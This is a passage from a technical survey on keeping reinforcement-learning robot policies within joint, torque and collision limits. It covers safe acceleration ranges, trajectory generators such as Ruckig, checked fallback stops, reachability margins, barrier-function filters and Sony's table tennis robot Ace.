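To solve these equations, the software must first work out the shape of the braking phase. It starts by assuming that the acceleration can change course at any moment, and calculates when the joint would reach full deceleration. It moves that moment to the next decision time, recalculates when the joint would come to rest, and moves that moment to the next decision time too. It then calculates when the deceleration must begin to ease off and shifts that moment as well. Once all the switching times fall on decision times, the only remaining unknown is the next acceleration, which a formula gives directly. The calculation takes 111 microseconds per joint.

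Kiemel and Kröger tested the method by feeding it random outputs at 10 hertz. In their sample trajectory, the safe range becomes very narrow at one point but never vanishes, and the joint stays within all four limits. An untrained network's outputs are much like these random ones, so the limits also hold during the early exploration that can damage a real robot.

The guarantee applies to the commanded trajectory of each joint, and only if the joint starts in a safe state. It extends to the real arm only as far as the controller keeps the tracking error small, and in Kiemel and Kröger's plots the measured acceleration differs visibly from the commanded values. The guarantee does not cover torque or collisions, which depend on several joints at once.

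### The comparison with penalties

The common alternative is to let the policy command any motion and reduce its reward when it breaks a limit. Kiemel and Kröger compared the two approaches on a simulated KUKA arm with seven joints. The policy had to keep all joints moving as fast as possible for five seconds, which means swinging each one back and forth between the ends of its range. With "hard" penalties, the reward dropped to zero whenever a joint broke a position or speed limit. With "soft" penalties, it fell gradually once a position or speed passed half its limit. They trained every network until it stopped improving and then ran 1,000 episodes for each setting. In the table, 1.00 is the limit.

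| Decision rate | Method | Average speed | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 Hz | Safe range | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 Hz | Soft penalties | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 Hz | Hard penalties | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 Hz | Safe range | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 Hz | Soft penalties | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
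| 20 Hz | Hard penalties | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

Only the policies with a safe range had no violations, and they were also the fastest. At 240 hertz, the policy with a safe range came within about one percent of the best possible average speed, which was 0.92. A penalty trains the policy to keep its distance from the limits, but this task rewards moving close to them. With a safe range, the policy can go right up to a limit because it can't exceed it.

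The task is a hard case for penalties because it rewards the policy for working at the limits all the time, and a penalty that starts at half the limit is bound to slow it down. In slower work, such as placing cups on a shelf, a penalised policy would presumably break its limits less often. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the kind of assurance each method offers than about how often penalties fail in general. The zeros in the table don't prove much by themselves, since a method that fails once in 500 episodes would complete 1,000 without a failure about one time in seven. Confidence that the method stays within the limits comes from the derivation, and the episodes mainly test whether the software implements it correctly.

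How often the policy decides also affected its performance. In the speed task, the policy did better at 240 hertz than at 20, and needed fewer than half as many training trajectories. In another task, the arm had to follow a rough path while balancing a ball on a plate, either keeping the ball where it was or just keeping it from falling off. The success rates were as follows.

| Decision rate | Ball stays in place | Ball stays on the plate |
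|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, no policy | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 240 Hz | 0.5% | 33.5% |
| 120 Hz | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| 20 Hz | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 2.5 Hz | 0.0% | 94.8% |

At 2.5 hertz, the policy can usually keep the ball on the plate but not in place, because the ball rolls too far between decisions. Kiemel and Kröger attribute the failures at 240 hertz to the trajectory controller, which smooths out rapid changes in acceleration, and to the ball's inertia, which delays its response. With a decision every four milliseconds, it is hard to identify which one moved the ball. Kiemel and Kröger ran the 20-hertz policy on a real arm without further adjustment.

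A policy that makes decisions less often also leaves more time for computation. Generating 1,000 seconds of motion, including the network's decisions and other safety checks, took 544 seconds at 240 hertz and 71 seconds at 20 hertz. Designers don't have to choose between safety and performance here, because the safe range allows the slower rate that the balancing task needs. But the limits hold at every rate in the table, so an arm can stay within them and still drop the ball.

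### Trajectory generators under the policy

A policy can output a target state instead of an acceleration and leave the route to an online trajectory generator. This program takes the joint's current state, the target state and a set of limits, and calculates the fastest motion between the two states within those limits. It runs quickly enough to recalculate whenever the target changes. Torsten Kröger, who co-authored the safe-range method, had earlier written a widely used generator, Reflexxes. Berscheid and Kröger (2021) presented an open-source successor, Ruckig, in *Jerk-limited Real-time Trajectory Generation with Arbitrary Target States*.

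The fastest motion of a single joint under limits on speed, acceleration and jerk has at most seven phases, and in each the jerk is at its positive limit, at its negative limit or zero. Ruckig tries 24 possible patterns of phases, solves each for the durations, and discards results that contain a negative duration or break a limit. The quickest remaining pattern gives the joint's minimum time.

The joints should also arrive together, so the quicker ones have to take longer. A joint can't always be slowed to match a given duration, because one that must arrive at a certain speed can't wait at the target. In one of Berscheid and Kröger's examples, a joint can cover its route in 1.35 to 2.0 seconds or in more than 2.6 seconds, but not in between. Ruckig finds these gaps for every joint, picks the shortest duration that all the joints can achieve, and recalculates the other joints' motions to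 match.

In a test with more than a billion random problems, Ruckig found a solution every time. For seven joints, it took 20 microseconds on average and 123 at worst, compared with 38 and 155 for Reflexxes. Ruckig's developers now say it is more than four times as fast as Reflexxes. Both are fast enough for a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. Berscheid and Kröger describe one application in which a robot shares its space with a worker. When the worker comes too close, Ruckig lowers the speed limit toward that person to almost zero, keeps the limit in the opposite direction high, and redirects the arm toward a safe position within one control cycle.

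Reflexxes and Ruckig rely on being able to adjust the motion continuously. Kiemel and Kröger tested what happens without continuous adjustment by using Reflexxes to find the highest permissible acceleration at each decision of a policy. At 300 decisions a second, the result was almost the same as with their own method. At 10 a second, the joint broke its position and speed limits. At 4 a second, it stayed well within both. A generator can still run in the fast loop below a slow policy, where it keeps adjusting the motion between decisions, but a designer can't take a formula from that loop and apply it at the policy's pace.

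These generators are weakest at enforcing position limits. The 2021 version of Ruckig has no position limits. A policy could ask for a speed of 2 rad/s at a point 0.1 radians from the end of a joint's range, and Ruckig would produce a motion that stays within the speed, acceleration and jerk limits but leaves the joint no room to stop. Ruckig's *Tutorial*, the current documentation, describes position limits in the commercial version. The program rejects targets from which a violation would be inevitable, but there is no strict guarantee that a valid path exists for the remaining targets, and in rare cases the program returns an error along with an invalid trajectory. The surrounding software needs a fallback action for the arm in those cases.

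The other three limits are firmer. If the optional checks confirm that the present and target states are within the limits, the *Tutorial* guarantees them for the whole trajectory. The checks include the look ahead at speed from the previous example, in the form

$$|\ddot q|\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,\dddot q_{\max}\,\big(\dot q_{\max}-|\dot q|\big)} .$$

A joint that accelerates at 10 rad/s² under a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³ must be at least 0.5 rad/s below its speed limit. If something pushes the joint outside these bounds, Ruckig first brings its speed and acceleration back within them as fast as it can, regardless of position.

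Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2024), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator*, pass a learned policy's outputs through a trajectory generator and add position limits. They test this on a simulated heavy-duty crane arm, which swings easily when commands are abrupt. The policy runs at 20 hertz and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of three telescoping joints. Software converts each number to a speed within a safe range. The generator turns that speed into a smooth profile at 1,000 hertz, and a controller tracks the profile at 2,000 hertz.

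The safe range contains the speeds that meet two conditions. First, the joint must be able to reach the speed within the next 50 milliseconds under its acceleration and jerk limits, which the generator calculates. Second, the joint must still be able to stop from that speed before the end of its travel. A table computed before training gives the highest such speed for each distance from the end. Looking up this speed takes much less computation than planning a stop at every decision.

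Yet the combination can easily lose recursive feasibility. The table is computed for one uninterrupted stop, while the generator brings the acceleration back to zero at the end of every 50-millisecond step. With the limits used in the simulation (0.15 m/s, 1 m/s² and 100 m/s³), an uninterrupted stop from full speed takes about 12 mm, and a stop in separate steps takes about 16 mm. A joint that is 13 mm from its end at full speed is safe according to the table, but the generator can't slow it down enough in the next step to satisfy the table again, so no permitted speed remains. Either computing the table for stepwise braking or allowing a whole stop to run across several decisions would fix this. The published plots show a successful reach within the limits, but one good run can't rule out a failure that occurs only near the end of a joint's range. Kiemel and Kröger do the tedious work of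 shifting switching times to the grid of decisions to prevent this failure.

### Planners that learn the limits

In all of these systems, formulas between the network and the motors enforce the limits. Retraining the network doesn't affect these formulas, and an engineer can verify them without knowing what the network has learned. Other systems instead train the network to respect the limits. They can handle constraints that nobody has a convenient formula for, such as keeping a tray level, but any assurance then depends on how the trained network behaves.

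In *Fast Kinodynamic Planning on the Constraint Manifold with Deep Neural Networks*, Kicki, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a network to output a complete movement as two B-splines, one for the path and one for its timing. Software sets the control points at both ends, so every movement starts and ends at the required position and speed. The network determines the movement in between, and learns to keep speed, acceleration and torque within their limits, avoid collisions, and meet the task's other constraints.

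During training, each constraint $i$ has a weight and a violation budget $\bar C_i$, the amount of violation that the designer will tolerate. After each round, the logarithm of the weight changes in proportion to

$$\log\frac{L_i}{\bar C_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the measured violation. Constraints that exceed their budget gain weight, and those below it lose weight. This spares the designer from balancing a dozen penalties by hand, a problem that the soft and hard penalties in the earlier comparison leave unsolved. But once a violation is within its budget, the pressure to reduce it further fades, so the training aims for small violations rather than none.

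On a simulated KUKA arm that had to carry a 12 kg box upright from one table to another, the planner reached the goal in all 100 trials, and 95 of the movements broke no constraint. The best conventional planner in the comparison produced 74 valid movements, which took twice as long on average to execute and over 250 times as long to compute. This is an excellent result for a planner, but it would be a poor safety guarantee, because an arm that executed such a movement every ten seconds would break some constraint about 18 times an hour.

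Kicki, Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee that a movement satisfies the constraints. They accept small violations as harmless in most practical settings, which is reasonable if the limits already include a margin. In 2024, Kicki and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, so the planner no longer needs a full model of the task. Training penalises violations only in the average movement the network proposes, on the assumption that the deployed robot will run that movement and not the random variations around it. In simulated air hockey, the planner hit the puck harder than a method that builds the constraints into its action space. It also had the largest violations of the joint speed limits among the methods compared, though these were still small.

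On the real table, part of the protection came from mounting the mallet on a gas spring and a foam core, which could absorb a slight push into the table. The mallet still flipped over occasionally during fast movements. The control software included a small safety layer, but it only guarded against faulty or skipped commands and could not enforce any of the constraints the network had learned.

A learned planner produces a whole movement, unlike a penalised policy that outputs single steps, so software can check the movement before the arm starts and discard it if its speed, acceleration or torque is too high at any point. The check rejects the five bad movements in a hundred, so staying within the limits no longer depends on training. If the arm is at rest when a movement is rejected, it can stay where it is. In air hockey, however, the planner may replace a movement halfway through a swing,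 when the arm cannot stay put. The check then works only if the arm has another movement, already known to be safe, that it can carry out from its present state.

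## Checking torque and collisions before a movement runs

An arm's backup movement is usually a stop. Software plans the stop from the state the arm is about to enter, checks it before the arm gets there, and runs it if the policy's next choice fails a check. This lets the robot respect limits on the torque a movement needs and the distance to other objects, which can't be expressed as a safe range for a single joint.

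### Limits that involve several joints at once

Software can calculate the safe range of accelerations for each joint separately, but the torque a joint needs also depends on how the other joints are moving. For example, an arm with two weightless links, each half a metre long, stretched out horizontally with a 3 kg load at the end, needs 29 N m at the shoulder to hold the load still. If the elbow accelerates the load upward at 10 rad/s², the shoulder needs another 15 N m to stay where it is. With the elbow bent at a right angle, the same acceleration adds only 7.5 N m. The off-diagonal entries of the inertia matrix $M$ in the rigid-body equation describe these effects. An acceleration that is harmless for the elbow can therefore overload the shoulder, depending on the arm's posture and the shoulder's own motion.

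Collisions depend on combinations of joint angles too. A shoulder angle that is safe with the elbow bent can drive the hand into the table when the elbow is straight. Collisions also depend on the surroundings, which the arm's specification doesn't describe.

### A stop in reserve

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, add both checks to their earlier safe-range method. The network decides ten times a second, so each choice gives a motion for the next 0.1 seconds. Before the arm runs it, the software does the following:

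1. It adds a braking trajectory that brings all joints to rest as fast as a set of acceleration and jerk limits allows.
2. It runs the segment and the braking trajectory in a physics simulator.
3. If both pass the checks, the arm runs the segment, and the software stores the new braking trajectory.
4. If either fails, the arm runs the next 0.1 seconds of the braking trajectory stored earlier.

Kiemel and Kröger call the stored trajectory an alternative safe behaviour, but it is more commonly called a fallback trajectory. It is a movement to a safe rest state that software has checked in advance. The simulator measures the distances between chosen pairs of objects 100 times per simulated second, and the software rejects the movement if any distance falls below 1 cm. The simulator also reads the torque at every joint 240 times per simulated second.

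The arm always has a safe option because, at every decision, the software holds a checked trajectory that takes the arm from its present state to rest. The proof is by induction. At the first decision, the arm is still and clear of obstacles, so staying still is such a trajectory. Suppose the software holds one at some later decision. If the new segment and its stop pass the checks, the arm runs the segment and arrives at the start of the new stop. If they fail, the arm runs 0.1 seconds of the old stop, and the remainder, which passed earlier, starts from the arm's new state. Either way, the software holds a checked trajectory to rest at the next decision. This gives recursive feasibility without a formula for the set of safe states.

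The proof assumes that the simulation matches reality. Kiemel and Kröger assume the position and shape of every obstacle are known, and they don't cover obstacles that move on their own. For those, they suggest virtual walls that keep the arm out of the area. The torque check needs accurate link masses, though an engineer can compensate for some error by lowering the torque limits. The arm must follow the planned motion closely, and each check must finish within 0.1 seconds.

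The distance check can also miss collisions. If two hands move past each other at a relative speed of 2 m/s, the distance between them can change by 1 cm in five milliseconds. Two checks ten milliseconds apart could both show 1 cm of clearance even if the hands touched briefly halfway between the checks. A larger safety distance or more frequent checks would fix this.

In 900 simulated episodes of eight seconds each, the arms had to reach as many random target points as possible. The largest robot was a humanoid with four arms and 33 joints, for which the software monitored 610 pairs of links. No collisions occurred in any configuration, with either random or trained networks, but the smallest distance was 0.19 cm, well below the required 1 cm. Kiemel and Kröger attribute the shortfall to how often the software checked distances and to tracking error.

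For the two-armed humanoid ARMAR-6, they also measured what the collision check costs.

| Training | Check in operation | Targets per episode | Episodes with a collision | Decisions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random outputs) | No | 0.07 | 75.0% | – |
| Without check | No | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Without check | Yes | 14.86 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| With check | Yes | 16.08 | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| With check, rewards from the planned motion | Yes | 17.60 | 0.0% | 7.0% |

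Training without the check barely reduced collisions. Adding the check to an already trained network prevented them, but the robot reached a fifth fewer targets because the software replaced almost one in four of the network's decisions. A network trained with the check learned to avoid choices that would fail, and the best version reached only about 5 percent fewer targets.

To test the torque check, Kiemel and Kröger lowered the torque limits by 40 percent so that the trained networks would often exceed them. The check reduced the share of episodes in which a single industrial arm exceeded the limits from 52.3 percent to zero, but it also lowered the arm's score from 8.90 targets to 8.20. With two arms, the share fell from 84.3 percent to zero and the score from 8.43 to 6.18.

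The checks require a lot of computation. On a desktop processor, both together took about 20 milliseconds per decision for one arm and 53 for ARMAR-6, averaged over the slowest episode. The four-armed robot took 161 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between decisions. The method ran in real time on a real KUKA arm. After training, Kiemel and Kröger turned a monitor so that it blocked a target. The arm braked before reaching it, and the network needed no retraining.

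### Room for tracking error

The simulated path is a single line through space, but the real arm may be slightly to either side of it. A reachable set accounts for this by including every position the robot might occupy during the movement. For a plan with parameters $k$ and duration $T$, it is

$$R(k)=\{\,p(t;k)+e\ :\ 0\le t\le T,\ e\in E\,\},$$

where $p(t;k)$ is the planned position at time $t$ and $E$ contains all possible tracking errors. The plan passes if $R(k)$ doesn't touch an obstacle.

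For example, suppose the front of a robot's hand is at rest 20 cm from a wall. The plan accelerates it toward the wall at $k$ m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate for another half second, so the hand travels $0.25k$ metres. If the policy picks $k=0.78$, the planned path ends 19.5 cm away, just short of the wall. But with a tracking error of up to 2 cm, the real hand could hit the wall. The safe choices satisfy

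$$0.25\,k+0.02\le 0.20,$$

so $k$ can be at most 0.72. Software can compute the set for all values of $k$ in advance and pick out the part for the policy's choice when the robot runs.

The difficulty is finding the 2 cm. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, point out that engineers commonly enlarge obstacles by a rule-of-thumb margin, which guarantees nothing. They calculate the margin by treating the problem as a chase. A simple planning model moves however it likes within its limits, and a detailed model of the robot pursues it. The margin is the largest gap that can open up when the robot's controller does its best and the plan and the wind do their worst:

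$$e_{\max}=\min_{\text{controller}}\ \max_{\text{plan, wind}}\ \max_t\ \|x(t)-x_{\text{plan}}(t)\| .$$

The calculation yields both the margin and a controller that keeps the robot within it. Because the calculation doesn't require a map, an engineer can run it once and use the result in any environment. This controller takes over only when the tracking error grows large, and an ordinary controller handles tracking the rest of the time.

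Because the margin covers the worst plan, it holds for any policy that respects the planning model's limits, including an untrained one. The margin is also large. It was 0.9 m for a simulated drone with planned speeds of up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, so the planner would treat any gap narrower than 1.8 m as closed. In another drone example, the smallest margin was 1.11 m, while the measured error never exceeded 0.45 m.

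The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. A problem with four variables took about 12 hours on a laptop. A seven-joint arm has fourteen variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, and with 41 grid points for each variable, the table would have about $4\times10^{22}$ entries. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a neural network, which also learns how the margin grows with planning speed. The robot can then plan fast in the open and slow down near obstacles, where it needs a smaller margin. Over 20 simulated runs with a car, this cut the average time to the goal from 37.3 seconds to 22.5, without collisions. A planner with no safety guarantee took 10.9 seconds but collided in 35 percent of its runs. With the neural network, the margin is no longer a proven bound,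 and the paper leaves formal guarantees to future work.

### Learning to choose among checked plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) uses the plan parameters $k$ as the action space for reinforcement learning. After the policy picks $k$, software checks the reachable set of the whole plan, including its final stop. If the set touches an obstacle, the software looks for other values of $k$ that pass. If it finds none in time, the robot makes the stop from its previous plan, and the induction argument applies as before. The method estimates tracking error from a sample of movements, so its safety theorem depends on that sample including the worst case.

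*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) drops the fixed form of the plan. The policy outputs one action at a time, and a learned model of the surroundings predicts the next several actions. Software then uses 500 recorded time steps of the robot responding to random commands to calculate a reachable set for this sequence. It fits a linear model around each planned step and enlarges the set to cover noise and the linear model's error. If the set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the actions step by step to separate the two. If that fails or takes too long, the robot falls back on the last safe plan. The learned model of the surroundings affects only how good the plans are, but the safety guarantee depends on the recorded data representing the robot well.

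They compared this method with RTS in simulation, on a small wheeled robot and on a drone.

| Robot | Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Black-box reachability | 57% | 0% | 50 ms |
| Wheeled robot | RTS | 52% | 0% | 101 ms |
| Wheeled robot | No safety layer | 42% | 48% | 10 ms |
| Drone | Black-box reachability | 76% | 0% | 60 ms |
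| Drone | RTS | 66% | 0% | 261 ms |
| Drone | No safety layer | 54% | 59% | 21 ms |

Both methods prevented every collision here, and the policies reached the goal more often with them than without. In another test, with a six-rotor drone in wind, RTS collided in 2 percent of cases and the black-box method in none. Selim and colleagues don't explain the RTS collisions. One possible cause is a tracking-error estimate that did not fully cover the wind. Selim and colleagues developed the black-box method, but their comparison still counts against the view that fixed plans are inherently safer, since free sequences of actions did at least as well on every measure in the table.

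A policy can also leave more of the planning to software. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the policy outputs only a subgoal, which is a target position for the robot. A trajectory optimiser then searches for a smooth series of waypoints that ends as close to the subgoal as possible, with obstacle avoidance as a constraint. If the policy picks a subgoal inside an obstacle, the path should therefore stop short of the obstacle. A second learned policy follows the waypoints.

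Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot pushes a box to a goal. With a car-like robot on the easier course, their method succeeded in 88 percent of episodes and never violated the constraints. The strongest of the other methods, which trained the policy to respect the constraints, succeeded in 83 percent but spent an average of 14 time steps per episode in violation. On the harder course, their method succeeded in 58 percent of episodes with an average of 0.25 steps in violation, compared with 38 percent and 42 steps for the other method. When they replaced the optimiser with a policy trained to reach subgoals safely, violations rose to between 7 and 40 steps per episode, depending on the robot. A real Franka arm then pushed the box to the goal in eight of ten trials without violations. The rival method also had no violations but never got the box to the goal.

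These results are very good, but they don't guarantee safety, and each optimisation takes about 0.76 seconds. The optimiser checks distances only at the waypoints, and a shortcut that saves computation allowed some violations during training. Yang and colleagues add that perception or model errors make safety hard to guarantee, and that the learned follower may leave the planned path. The optimiser keeps extra distance from obstacles to allow for such errors, but nothing proves that this distance is large enough.

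### Arms that work near people

People can move without warning, so Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, calculate every place a person could reach before the arm has stopped. The calculation relies on a safety standard's assumption that no body part moves faster than 2 m/s, and on sensors that locate the body's joints within a known error.

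The policy outputs a target angle for each joint every 200 milliseconds. Software plans a trajectory to the target. For every 4-millisecond step along it, the software also plans a fallback trajectory that slows the arm to a stop on the same path. To check for collisions, the software encloses the moving arm and the person's possible positions in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. If none of the arm's capsules touches any of the person's before the arm stops, the arm may take the next step. Otherwise, it follows the last fallback that passed this check. One check takes half a millisecond on average.

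The fallback can brake at up to 10 rad/s², with a jerk limit of 400 rad/s³. In normal operation, the arm's limits are 2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³. With the fallback's limits, a joint turning at 2 rad/s stops in 0.23 seconds, during which a person could come 45 cm closer. With the normal limits, it would take 1.13 seconds, and the person could cover more than two metres. An arm that could only brake that gently would have to stand still most of the time whenever someone was in the room.

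Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recorded human movements. They report that it improved learning considerably, because collisions no longer cut episodes short. The shield guarantees that the arm will have stopped before anyone touches it, but a person can still walk into the stationary arm. The basic version assumes that the controller follows the trajectory exactly, though Thumm and Althoff point to an extension that allows for deviations.

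All of these fallbacks assume that standing still is safe. Wang and Althoff use the same combination of intended and fail-safe trajectories for cars, where that assumption is less obviously true. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020) note in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* that a car that stops abruptly on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Stopping is usually safer for an arm on a table, but the engineer must still check that it can stop anywhere along its path without dropping or crushing something.

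### Does the safety come from the filter or from the primitive?

Every system in this section contains a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and changes or replaces any that would break a constraint. Many papers call it a shield or a safety layer. Perhaps the safety comes entirely from this filter, and would be the same if the policy output something other than motion primitives. The induction argument supports this view because it doesn't depend on the form of the action. It requires only a prediction of where the next segment leads and a stopping motion from there that has been checked. In Kiemel and Kröger's system, the policy chooses just one acceleration per joint, and software supplies the stopping motion.

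Filters can also correct actions one step at a time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an overview of such filters, lists several kinds that work with reinforcement learning. A common kind uses a barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The filter permits an action only if

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose the policy commands the speed of a hand 11 cm from a wall, and $h$ is the distance minus a margin of 1 cm. With $\alpha=5$ per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. If the policy asks for 0.8, the filter passes on 0.5.

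For many robots, including arms under torque control, this condition is linear in the action $u$ and has the form $g^{\top}u\le b$. The nearest permitted action is then

$$u'=u-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g^{\top}u-b}{g^{\top}g}\Big)\,g ,$$

which takes microseconds to compute. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) uses a correction of this type with learned linear models of the constraints. It needs three lines of code and works with any algorithm that outputs continuous actions. With several constraints, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem instead.

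ATACOM, another step-by-step method, changes the action space instead of correcting the actions. As Kiemel and Kröger describe it, the policy explores only directions tangent to the surface on which the constraints hold. For a joint with an upper limit, a slack variable $\mu$ turns the limit into an equation, $q+\mu^2/2=q_{\max}$. To keep the equation true, the velocities must satisfy $\dot q+\mu\dot\mu=0$, so the policy's output $a$ can only move the joint at

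$$\dot q=\frac{a\,\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}} .$$

As the joint nears its limit, $\mu$ goes to zero and so does the speed, whatever the policy outputs. A real controller also needs a correction that returns the joint to the surface when it drifts off, because the controller works in discrete steps.

Step-by-step filters have worked well in simulation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes training a drone to follow a path with a filter, with a penalty and with neither. Only the versions that ran with the filter stayed in the safe region throughout. Selim and colleagues also tested the 2018 method. It had no collisions in three of their four tasks and a 7 percent collision rate in the fourth, where the drone flew in wind.

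So a policy doesn't need motion primitives to be safe. But the barrier function $h$ in a step-by-step filter must still encode which states allow the arm to stay safe. If $h$ measures only distance and the policy commands torque, the filter may not react to a wall until the arm can no longer stop in time. The square-root speed limit from the previous section solves this for one joint, but a suitable $h$ is hard to find for seven joints among obstacles. Kiemel and Kröger criticise an earlier filter for arms on these grounds, since its guarantee fails when its constraints conflict and no action satisfies them all. A checked stop avoids the search for $h$ because the software tests only the stopping movement it would use.

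A known path helps in several ways. The first is a more accurate prediction. Recall the load on a half-metre link that accelerates at 20 rad/s² under 15 N m. After a tenth of a second, it has turned about 0.1 radians and moves at 2 rad/s, and braking at 10 rad/s² takes another 0.2. If the load weighs 2 kg and not the 3 kg in the model, it accelerates at 30 rad/s² and comes to rest after 0.6 radians instead of 0.3. A controller that tracks a planned path would correct most of this error as it arose, so the check would need a much smaller margin. (The torque check would still be wrong about the load.)

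The margin can be smaller still if every path has a fixed form. The 0.9 m margin in the drone example covers plans that change direction instantly at the worst moment. If every plan is known to be a smooth reach, an engineer can calculate a margin for smooth reaches alone.

Few parameters also make it easier to find a replacement for a rejected plan. A plan with three parameters and ten candidate values for each gives 1,000 options, which software can search. The wheeled robot's free sequence has two commands for each of eight steps, so ten candidate values for each command would give $10^{16}$ options. Selim and colleagues therefore had to develop a method that follows gradients.

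A policy that outputs 100 milliseconds of motion at a time leaves time to check each movement before it runs. A physics simulation that takes 20 milliseconds can't fit between the commands of a torque policy running at 1,000 hertz, which are 1 millisecond apart. A barrier filter can run between those commands, but only if someone has found the barrier function.

Committing to a path also has a drawback, because the surroundings can change in the meantime. On the real arm, Kiemel and Kröger's software computes each segment one decision ahead, so a movement in progress can be based on information up to 0.2 seconds old. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time. Thumm and Althoff's policy still decides only five times a second, but their software reduces the delay by rechecking the path every 4 milliseconds. The same person moves less than a centimetre between checks.

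## A complete system: Sony's table tennis robot Ace

Ace is a robot arm that plays table tennis against people. Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues presented it in *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (*Nature*, 2026). The arm has two sliding joints and six rotating ones. Its policy for rallies trains entirely in simulation, while its serves come from a library of movements that the engineers tested in advance. Ace combines a learned policy, a set of safe choices calculated before every decision, a trajectory generator and a fallback, and runs them fast enough to return a smash.

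### Sixteen numbers every 32 milliseconds

During a rally, the policy makes a decision every 32 milliseconds, using 157 numbers as input. Of these, 120 give the ball's last 15 positions and spins, with the time of each measurement. Another 34 describe the joints and the racket. The last three set the kind of shot by specifying where the ball should land and how much weight to give aim and spin.

The joint positions, velocities and accelerations among these inputs are planned values, not measurements. The software takes them from the end of the segment the arm is currently following, because the next segment has to begin there. Because each plan continues from an earlier plan, tracking error can't push the plan out of the safe set, and the guarantees that follow concern only the commanded path.

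The policy outputs 16 numbers, two per joint, which select the position and velocity the joint should have 32 milliseconds later. If the numbers were ordinary coordinates, the joint could almost never reach the position and velocity they specified in time. For example, a joint with the limits of the Franka arm's first joint has a range of 5.8 radians, a top speed of 2.62 rad/s in either direction and a maximum acceleration of 10 rad/s². In 32 milliseconds, it can change its velocity by at most 0.32 rad/s and end up at most 0.005 radians from where constant velocity would have taken it. It can therefore reach fewer than one in 4,000 of the combinations within its position and velocity limits.

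The two numbers also constrain each other. A joint that gains the full 0.32 rad/s has to accelerate at its limit the whole time, which leaves only one possible final position. A separate safe range for each number, like the one that Kiemel and Kröger calculate for acceleration, would therefore include unreachable pairs. The reachable pairs form a narrow, slanted polygon whose size and shape depend on the joint's current state.

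Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, describe how Ace turns the policy's output into a point in this polygon. For each joint, the output is a pair $a=(a_1,a_2)$ in a fixed square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The software then does the following:

1. It finds a point well inside the polygon, $p_c$, to serve as the centre.
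2. It takes the direction from the centre of the square to $a$ and stretches it to suit the proportions of the polygon.
3. It follows this direction from $p_c$ to the edge of the polygon, at $p_{\text{edge}}$.
4. It goes as far toward that edge, in proportion, as $a$ lies toward the edge of the square:

$$p = p_c + \max(|a_1|,|a_2|)\,\big(p_{\text{edge}}-p_c\big).$$

An output of (0.5, −0.25) gives a target halfway to the edge, and (1, −0.5), which points in the same direction, gives a target on the edge.

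The mapping from outputs to targets is one-to-one and covers every permitted target, so the policy can still produce every motion that the limits allow. The software can also run the mapping backwards, for example to convert a demonstrated movement into the outputs that would have produced it. Without the stretching in the second step, evenly spread outputs would give targets bunched together in parts of the polygon, and the policy would need more attempts during training to explore the rest.

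To rule out dead ends, the polygon contains only targets that the joint can reach in a state within its control invariant set. Richter and colleagues point out that this set provides recursive feasibility, whereas the mapping ensures only that the current choice is feasible.

### The smoothest path to the target

Many paths lead to the same position and velocity. To pick one, the software divides the 32 milliseconds into four intervals of 8 milliseconds and keeps the jerk constant within each, so the path consists of four cubic pieces. Let $u_k$ be the jerk in interval $k$ and $x_k=(q_k,\dot q_k,\ddot q_k)$ the joint's state at the start of that interval. The software solves

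$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_3}\quad & \tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{3}u_k^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=x_{\text{start}},\qquad x_{k+1}=A\,x_k+B\,u_k,\\
& u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\\
& x_{\min}\le x_k\le x_{\max}\quad (k=1,2,3),\\
& x_4\in\mathcal X_\infty,\qquad (q_4,\dot q_4)=p .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line asks for the path with the smallest sum of squared jerks. The constraints below it have these meanings:

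- The path begins in the state in which the previous segment ends.
- Each state follows from the one before by the arithmetic of motion under constant jerk, which the matrices $A$ and $B$ contain. Over an interval of length $h$, for instance, the velocity changes by $h\,\ddot q_k+\tfrac{h^2}{2}u_k$.
- The jerk stays within its limits in every interval.
- Position, velocity and acceleration are within their limits at the three boundaries between intervals.
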